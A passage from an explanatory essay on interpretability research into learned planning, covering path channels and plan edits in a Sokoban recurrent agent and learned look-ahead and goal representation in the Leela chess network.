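In 1,000 episodes on ordinary levels, the agent stood still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more ticks, and the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate over those ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same with similar probes, one of which predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Their results also help to explain pacing. At the start of a cycle, the plan scored 51% on the F1 measure, which penalizes both false and missed predictions, compared with 68% at similar moments when the agent was not pacing. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 when the agent was not pacing.

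Bush and colleagues also saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The versions with a readable plan were generally the ones that solved more levels when given extra time. This is the best evidence against the idea that extra time only helps the network process the picture.

### Making the agent follow another plan

A readable plan could still be a by-product, like activation B in the toy mouse, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan directly. Each probe has a direction in activation space for each value, such as "right" or "never". They added the direction for the value they wanted to the activations at chosen squares.

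The experiment used 200 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route to a target. The unedited agent takes the short route. The edit added "never" to squares on the short route at every step. It also added the direction of the long route at that route's first square, or at the box's starting square, until the agent or box had gone that way. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used random directions of similar size.

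| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random direction | Box takes the long route | Same, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some of the controls did surprisingly well, and their success varied widely between random directions, with standard deviations above 30 points in all the tests of the agent's route. Almost any strong disturbance of the short route may sometimes send the agent the other way. The box edits in the third layer are the most convincing, because random directions almost never worked there.

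These edits were on simple levels and changed one decision. The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on 24,000 positions from hard levels. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they changed the activations h just enough to bring the probe's score up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p)/‖p‖²,

where p is the probe's direction. If h = (1, 3), p = (1, 1) and α = 10, the score h·p is 4, so the formula adds 3 to each activation and the new score is 10. If the score is already above 10, nothing changes.

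The table compares four probes. The average effect is the share of edits that changed the agent's action as intended. In the best-case column for the push probe, a position is a success if any of the other three directions worked without obviously ruining the level.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next push from each square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
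| Agent's next move from each square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The planned pushes drive what the agent does, and its walking mostly follows from them. Edits to the planned pushes tended to fail when the new push would have got a box stuck. When the researchers imposed a poor plan for a few steps and then stopped, the network usually formed a better one and followed that.

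In Bush and colleagues' levels, the edit covered only the short route and one square of the long one. The network filled in the rest of the long route, and the box still ended up on a target, so the edit changed the route but not its end. Whatever makes the plan end at a target lies outside the activations the researchers edited.

### How a path grows along a corridor

The probes show what the plan is but not how the network computes it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of that computation from the weights. They inspected all 96 channels of their DRC by hand and found 20 that each represent pushing a box in one direction. A strong activation at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Ten other channels do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. They call these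 59 the path channels.

The layers update these channels with kernels, which are windows of weights. The same kernel applies at every square, so it can contain a general rule about neighbouring squares. The most important rule is that a box that will be pushed right from one square will then be on the square to the right, so it will probably be pushed right from there too. Another set of weights applies the rule in reverse, working back from the target.

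An invented corridor of eight squares shows how this builds a path. The agent is on square 1, a box is on square 2, and the target is on square 8, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 2 to 7. Here the "push right" channel holds only 0s and 1s, and it starts with 1s at square 2, where the box is, and square 7, just before the target. At each tick, a square becomes 1 if it or a neighbour was 1, except that a stop signal keeps squares 1 and 8 at 0.

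| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one tick | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two ticks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two ends meet after two ticks, whereas a path growing only from the box would have taken five. If the target is on square 5 instead, the channel starts with 1s at squares 2 and 4, and one tick completes the path. The same rule applies in both cases, with only the starting squares and the stop signal changed.

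The real network has graded activations and separate copies of the plan in each layer. Its planned paths can also turn corners, because some kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels are weaker than the ones for going straight, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue ahead. Where two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other, and usually the stronger one stays active. After the agent pushes a box, activations that respond to the box's new position cancel the part of the path the box has already covered.

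The network discards a route that hits a dead end because the path picks up a negative activation at the wall. The same kernels that extend a path then carry the negative value back along it, square by square. In one large test level, a path growing back from the target went straight at a junction, turned, and hit a wall. The negative value spread back to the junction and weakened that branch, and the path grew along the other branch until it met the box's path. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and drew a path through the wall.

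They also tested the account on the whole network. In one experiment, they removed the information that a group of channels had kept from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could compute afresh from the previous picture. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels. So the plan is stored mainly, but not entirely, in the path channels.

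Another test used long zigzag levels. The original network, with its output stage replaced so that it could play on bigger grids, failed on zigzags of 16 by 16 squares or more because the activations faded along the path. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. This fix would be hard to predict without knowing how the paths grow.

Four more networks trained with different random seeds developed similar path channels and kernels, so this finding has been replicated better than most findings about the maze and Heist agents. But all five networks have the same architecture and learned the same game. In the main network, the researchers could not label 21 channels, and they don't know what determines when it switches from one box to another. They also could not explain why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network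 selects.

### From a value function to path channels

The full title of the June 2025 preprint included the phrase "a transition model and value function". A transition model describes how the world changes after an action, and a value function estimates how much reward will follow. Planning programs usually have both. The researchers also wrote that they had found a mesa-optimizer, the kind of network that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, and had located its learned value function.

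The conference version, published the next year, makes narrower claims. Its title, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), names parts of the network instead of parts of a planning program. The abstract says the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model" and calls the algorithm "planning-like", but does not mention a value function.

The narrower wording fits the evidence better. The kernels encode the fact that a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network processes each box separately and has no unified representation of the level. A full model would need one because one box can block another.

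The case for a value function was weaker. A value function for this game should depend on the length of the route. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a 20-step route is worth one point less than a ten-step route that ends the same way. The preprint reports that the path channels don't capture length, although their activations do determine which route survives, and negative values do spread from dead ends as they would in a planning program. The first route to connect to the target wins. That route is usually short, so the agent behaves as if it preferred short routes, without comparing their lengths.

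The critic estimates future reward, and probes could recover this estimate from the activations almost perfectly. The researchers suspect that the critic computes it by counting the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the actor and critic agree in this network because both use the same plan. The two may have disagreed in CoinRun because that network had no plan for them to use.

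### Where the targets come in

The network takes in the targets' positions in at least two ways. The first is through the encoder, which processes the picture before the recurrent layers. Its weights respond to the colour of a target and activate squares a short distance away, on the side from which a box would arrive. Paths that grow backward start from these squares, like the 1 on square 7 in the corridor. The encoder feeds every layer at every tick, so the network receives the targets' positions nine times before each move.

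The target also enters the plan through eight channels that mostly mark targets, some of them together with boxes or the agent. These channels help stop a path when it reaches a target. One channel in the last layer matches target positions with an F1 score of 97.8%. Another has one sign for empty targets and boxes not yet on a target, and the opposite sign for targets with a box on them, so the network distinguishes filled targets from empty ones.

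When Taufeeque and colleagues ablated one of these channels in the second layer, the network's behaviour changed on 18 of 20 levels. But that channel also carries information about boxes and the agent's future positions, so the result doesn't show that the agent specifically lost track of its targets.

The obvious next experiment is to write a target into these activations at an empty square and see whether the agent pushes a box there. This Sokoban version of the edit to the maze agent's cheese channels isn't included in the work on DRC networks discussed here. The closest experiment is in the last row of the table of probes, where the researchers tried to change which existing target the agent would fill next. They succeeded only 4.6% of the time on average, and 13.2% in the best case.

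This result is only weak evidence against a goal slot. The probe was the least accurate of the four, so its direction may not be the one the network uses. The network may also have no single activation for "the target to fill next", since each box has its own path and competition among the paths could determine the order of the pushes. And the edit changed the activations at one square, while those at other squares still belonged to the old plan. The researchers suggest that such contradictions explain some of their failures.

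A better edit would copy the target channels in all three layers, at every tick, from a level with the target somewhere else. The encoder's output would have to stay unchanged, because replacing it too would amount to showing the network a different level, and success would add no new evidence. If the network then made a new set of pushes in a sensible order, that would mean the recurrent layers hold a target that can override the one on the screen. If it still pushed boxes toward the old target, the position in memory would be only a temporary copy of what is on the screen.

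Even if this worked, it would only change the agent's representation of where a target is, or at best which square the agent is heading for. It would not change the aim of putting boxes on targets. That aim is the same in every level, so the network doesn't need an activation that varies with it. The network could encode the aim as a constant, like C in the toy mouse, or only in its weights. Resampling between levels would detect neither, because the aim never varies.

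The mechanism suggests that the aim is in the weights. The encoder has learned to start paths at squares of the target's colour, from which they grow backward, and other weights stop paths at those squares. This process doesn't require a separate representation of the goal. To make the network push boxes into corners instead, someone would have to change the weights that start and stop the paths, and perhaps those that distinguish filled targets from empty ones. Repainting the corners in the target's colour would be much easier, but the agent would still be pushing boxes onto squares of that colour.

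One of the agent's rare failures is consistent with this account. In a level from the training set, it puts a box on a target, removes it to make room for a second box, then removes the second to put the first one back, and repeats this indefinitely. Each round gains 1 point for a placement and loses 1 for a removal, with a further penalty for each step. An agent that compared the whole level before and after a round would find no progress, but a network that extends a path from each box to a nearby target, one box at a time, can easily fall into this loop.

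### Search or learned heuristic

The 2024 paper defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network doesn't do this. They looked for activations that encoded a value for each competing plan and found none. The number of extra steps the agent needed for a level was also only weakly related to the number of positions that the standard algorithm A* examined. A year later, most of the same team described the same network as a mesa-optimizer.

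The later work removes one reason for doubt, that the network might only have memorized reactions to whole situations. The network holds several possible paths at the same time, extends them according to the rules of the game, drops those that run into walls, and chooses one of the rest. Someone who saw these steps written as a program would probably call it a search program. The network also does this for layouts it has never seen. It still formed plausible plans when Bush and colleagues added boxes, made walls appear in the middle of an episode, and even removed the agent from the level.

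On the other hand, each step is a local rule that responds to nearby squares. The rules extend a path straight ahead, turn it if that fails, weaken it if there is a wall, and keep the stronger direction. They are a strong example of the interlocking heuristics that Turner had in mind. The network also has biases that a search for the best plan would not need. Its paths tend to head toward boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and the target are within 10 to 15 squares of each other.

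Much of the disagreement is about what counts as evaluating an outcome. The network checks whether a path gets through, and it can choose one that does without comparing the rewards that different paths would bring. That is enough for a loose definition of search. Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition requires the system to represent an objective explicitly and use it to score its options. The published mechanism contains nothing that is clearly such an objective, so the 2025 claim of a mesa-optimizer depends on treating the strength of a path as its score.

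The Sokoban network is about halfway to Wentworth's general-purpose search, which takes its goal as an input. Its kernels can connect any box to any target in the picture, using the same routine for all four boxes. But every destination has to be a target on the screen, and all the network can do with a destination is push a box to it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found plans in a large convolutional network without recurrence, the kind in which Hubinger and colleagues thought a learned search less likely. A probe read the network's future pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the DRC's. The network formed its plan in the early and middle layers, within a single pass, and had to compute it again from scratch at every step. It solved only 59.4% of medium levels, and it can't use extra time. It may grow its paths much as the DRC does, with successive layers in place of ticks, but nobody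 in these studies has traced its kernels to find out.

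## Chess networks that look ahead toward a goal that never varies

Planning is harder in chess than in Sokoban because an opponent replies to every move. Most research on planning inside chess networks has used Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its network appears to look ahead in some positions, although it trained only on games where the goal was to win.

### One token for each square

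Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program. Besides its policy, the network has a value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search program uses the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value output to judge the resulting positions. Researchers looking for planning inside the network leave out the search program and let the network choose each move in a single pass. It still plays very well. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, mention a bot that reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess using only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network.

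The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, much as a language model treats a word, and has 768 activations for each square at each layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. An attention weight determines how much information one square receives from another, and each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 of them, one for each ordered pair of squares.

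The policy scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores future moves on the squares those moves involve. Similarly, *Chessformer* (2026) reports that in another chess network, features for tactics such as forks and pins were most active on the squares involved.

Leela's network learns from games that an earlier version of the engine plays against itself using search. It learns to predict the result of each game and how often the search visited each move. If the search spent 600 of its 800 visits on one move, the network's policy should give that move a probability of 75%. This is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes it as supervised distillation. The policy never receives a reward for winning, so the aim of winning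 influences it only through the search, which favours moves that seem to lead to a win.

### A knight sacrifice and the rook move that follows

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the black king on h8. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Without the rook move, the knight move would just lose a piece. Jenner and colleagues count both players' moves, so the rook move is the third.

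The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They also required that Leela give each of those moves at least 50% and that the opponent's reply be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. Look-ahead should be especially useful in these positions, so the results don't show how much Leela relies on it in ordinary games.

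Resampling required a second version of each puzzle that differed in one important detail. The researchers tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and kept those that made Leela rate the winning move poorly but hardly affected the weaker network's rating of it. In the knight puzzle, they chose a change on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king, so a piece there would block the rook's check.

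They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing the activations on one square at one layer with those from the altered version. In the early layers, replacing the activations on h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the two positions differed there. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from h4, where the rook would land two moves later, and in the late layers it came from g6, where the knight was about to land.

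The same sequence appeared on average across all the puzzles. At layer 10, resampling the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

For the rook move to influence the choice of the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. Attention head L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) often carries it. One of the head's 4,096 weights controls how much information the first move's landing square receives from the third's. When the researchers set that weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

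Other heads seem to help compute what a piece could do from its new square. Of the network's 360 heads, 22 attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. Testing this in the knight puzzle would mean blocking the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the rook's current square. The network could then still represent the rook move but not its consequences. Jenner and colleagues ran this test on puzzles that continue beyond the third move, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking at a random square, had little effect.

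Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. If h_y stands for the activations on square y, the probe for the knight puzzle gives each square the score

(U h_y) · (V h_g6),

where U and V are matrices that it learns, and predicts the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it was right in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. Even so, Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that the probe alone would not have convinced him of any claim about the mechanism.

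The effects are large in many puzzles but absent in others, and they are weaker when the first two moves land on different squares. The two moves share a landing square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. This often happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. L12H12 may have a different function in the remaining puzzles, because there the single weight mattered less than the rest of the head.

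These experiments also disrupt the plan without steering the network to a different one. Bush and colleagues made their Sokoban agent follow a different route by editing its planned moves, but Jenner said his team had no such result for Leela. Subtracting the probe's direction often spoiled the network's play, but so did random changes of similar size.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Resampling the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Resampling the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, so seven moves seems close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

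Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight puzzle is type 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. L12H12 responds most strongly to this pattern, whether it occurs in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. In type 122, where the third move captures the piece that just moved, no head stood out. L12H12 also mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in the rest.

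The network's use of one head at several depths suggests a general routine, but the differences between puzzle types suggest more specialized rules. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't show whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also looked for signs that Leela represents more than one line of play. Only 609 of about four million puzzles were suitable, because Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and make confident predictions about what would follow either one. Resampling the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This suggests that the network represents both lines at once. It doesn't show that the network compares them, because making one move less likely automatically makes the others more likely.

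A small test that Jenner described to Filan is closer to a comparison. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack, disrupting one left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects. The network seemed to treat either attack as enough to win. The team tried this on only a few puzzles and didn't include it in the paper.

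Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network by breaking its computation into features, each of which ideally has one meaning. For each of the network's top two moves, they identified the 100 most influential features. On average, the two moves shared only 7% of the combined set of features, and only 1.6% when the network clearly preferred one move. The network therefore works on different moves largely in parallel. This could be part of a search, but separate heuristics supporting each move would also produce this pattern.

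### Look-ahead, search or pattern recognition

In a LessWrong post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search. Look-ahead means that the network represents future moves in a line of play and uses them to choose its current move. Search also requires comparing several lines. A network could look ahead without searching if it considered one promising line and defaulted to a safe move when that line failed. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela does compare lines, but his paper doesn't show it.

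Another LessWrong user, p.b., argued that Leela may not look ahead. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. This multi-move pattern depends on whether the rook can use h4, so disrupting h4 would spoil it even in a network that doesn't look ahead.

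The two kinds of network would behave differently in unfamiliar positions. If no training game had included the bishop's defence, a network that looked ahead could still work through the moves and find that the bishop blocks the check, while one that relied on patterns would play the knight move and lose a piece.

Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A rule about rook checks on h4 could extend to the whole h-file, then to any file, then to checks by bishops, and eventually become a general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads are involved in many different positions.

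In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), p.b. tested the idea using Leela's value output. If the policy chooses the first move of a forced mate because the network has found the mate, the value output should give a high chance of winning. p.b. used 1,895 composed chess problems in which White has only one winning move, including 1,274 forced mates in fewer than ten moves. Composed problems don't resemble positions from real games, so stored patterns should be less useful.

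Leela chose the right first move in just over half of the problems. But it estimated White's chance of winning at only about 40% in the problems it solved, compared with about 30% in those it failed. It also solved long mates more often than short ones, although long mates require more calculation. Someone who had worked out the mate would have ignored the material, but when White was too far behind in material, Leela's estimate of White's chance of winning fell to zero, even in problems where the policy had chosen the winning move.

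Jenner thought that many of these problems were too hard for Leela, so it often found the first move by luck. His team had tried to exclude lucky guesses by discarding puzzles that the weaker network could solve. p.b. had avoided such a filter because it could look like choosing puzzles that networks are bad at. Jenner predicted that on p.b.'s problems Leela would be less confident, often get later moves wrong and show smaller effects in his team's experiments. Neither reported testing these predictions.

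Jenner and p.b. disagree less than their titles suggest. Jenner finds it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and p.b. accepts that the results fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead. The value test is good evidence that Leela doesn't usually calculate a line to its end, but weaker evidence about Jenner's filtered puzzles, which p.b. didn't test.

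### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network prefers after each layer. To do this, they removed what later layers would add, kept those layers' rescaling steps and passed the result to the policy output. They then had the resulting versions play one another. The table gives some of their Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%.

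| Last layer used (numbered from 0) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The steep rise at the end starts at about the depth where L12H12 carries information from the third move to the first, though these layers also do many other things. The network's preferred move often changes from layer to layer. In one puzzle with a mate in two, it favoured a queen move at the input, captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The knight sacrifice that forces mate became its preferred move only at the end.

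In other puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the full network played a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" using criteria similar to Jenner's. About 46% end in checkmate, and the solution involves a sacrifice in 87%. The network played a quiet move instead in 68% of the puzzles.

The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles, and look-ahead seemed to work much as usual. The third move's landing square was still unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 cut the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network therefore represented the winning continuation and used it to some extent, but still preferred another move.

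Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, such as protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. They found that the late layers increasingly favour such moves. When they steered the activations at layer 13 to put less emphasis on the opponent's threats, the network recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

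However, with the same edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles whose solution had not ranked first at any layer. The edit must therefore do more than recover solutions that the last layers had overridden. Sacrifices are often the right moves in puzzles, so a general push toward aggressive moves might have much the same effect.

Lin and colleagues traced a similar failure in the newer network. White could give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. Removing the feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which seems unrelated to the mate, raised the queen move's probability to 90.6%. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence. They examined one position in detail, which doesn't show how common such failures are.

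In these failures, a habit of playing safely overrides the look-ahead, as the heuristics view would predict. If a single objective determined the network's moves, one might expect the network to play a mate it had found over any quiet move. A defender of the single objective could reply that caution serves the aim of winning, because the look-ahead is uncertain and a sacrifice that fails usually loses the game.

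Two further results from Sandmann and colleagues count against that reply. On the forgotten puzzles, the search used in training gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. And in 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the policy chose. The value output evaluated positions one move later, so this doesn't prove that the network had enough information to choose correctly at the start. It does show that Leela's policy and value output can favour different moves, much as the actor and critic disagreed in CoinRun.

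### Why winning needs no variable

A network needs a variable only for something that changes. Winning is the aim of every game, just as putting boxes on targets is the aim of every Sokoban level, so training could build it into the weights. If the network had an activation for playing to win, it would be constant, like C in the toy mouse, and resampling would miss it. Researchers also can't train a probe to distinguish playing to win from playing to lose if the network always plays to win. Failing to find a representation of winning therefore wouldn't show that the network lacks one.

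Evidence that Leela looks ahead doesn't show that it represents a goal. Its policy learned to predict which moves a search would favour. It could learn that the search favours the knight move when the rook can reach h4, without representing why checkmate is desirable. Jenner wrote in his post that Leela could even carry out a search without explicitly representing the objective of winning. He thought it quite unlikely that Leela has a search that researchers could redirect to a new goal, though his team hadn't looked for one. He also said that their results couldn't show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing something else that usually goes along with winning.

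The value output depends on who is winning, which varies from position to position. Lin and colleagues found one feature in the last layer that is active across the chessboard when the network predicts a win, and another when it predicts a loss. But a feature can track who is winning without representing a goal. For such a feature to work as a goal slot, the policy would have to choose moves that increase it, and reversing it should make the network play skilfully to lose. None of these studies reports such an edit.

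The full engine comes closer to having a replaceable goal. Its search program looks for moves that lead to high-value positions. If someone reversed the values, the same program would look for ways to lose, although the policy would still suggest winning moves first. But people wrote that program, so its behavior isn't evidence of what a network learns in training.

The network's intermediate targets change from position to position. In the knight puzzle, h4 matters only in this position, and what the network stores there affects its current move. This is the closest the Leela experiments come to an editable target. To test whether it can be edited, researchers would have to write a different future move into the activations and see whether the network prepared for that move instead.

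In the position with the queen mate, Lin and colleagues took a feature that marks a square as defended by an enemy rook and copied it from g7 to h7. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, as expected if the rook defended h7. Like the edits to the cheese channels, this changed the network's representation of the position but not its goal of winning.

### Training with more than one aim

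One chess network did learn from games in which something other than the position varied. Maia-3 imitates human players of different strengths, and it receives a player's Elo rating k as a mixture of two learned vectors:

γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

A rating of 1000 gives 80% of the weak vector and 20% of the strong one, and a rating of 2500 gives half of each. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, changed only the rating, from 700 to 2500. Moves that lose a piece became much less likely. For forks, in which one piece attacks two others, the average depth of the attention heads that influenced the move increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers in the eight-layer network.

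A single variable can therefore change how a whole chess network plays. But Maia-3's designers supplied that variable, and it sets skill rather than a goal. A closer test of how a network represents goals would use one that plays to win in some games and to get itself checkmated in others, with an extra input indicating which goal applies. None of the chess studies discussed here trained or examined such a network.

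In the discussion of the 2024 post, p.b. suggested a similar experiment in which Leela would be retrained on helpmates, problems where both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead algorithm should adapt to helpmates much better than a large store of patterns. Jenner expected Leela to learn them faster than an untrained network, but mostly because of something closer to pattern recognition. Both either thought the result would be hard to interpret or doubted that it would distinguish between their views.

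A network trained to play for either a win or a loss would have to encode its current aim, so testing whether it uses the same skills for both aims would be more informative than looking for that encoding. Researchers could leave knights out of every training game in which the network plays to lose, then include them in such games during testing. If the network has one look-ahead routine that takes the aim as an input, it should plan knight moves that help it lose, using the same knight heads as when it plays to win. If it has separate heuristics for each aim, it should handle knights badly when it plays to lose.
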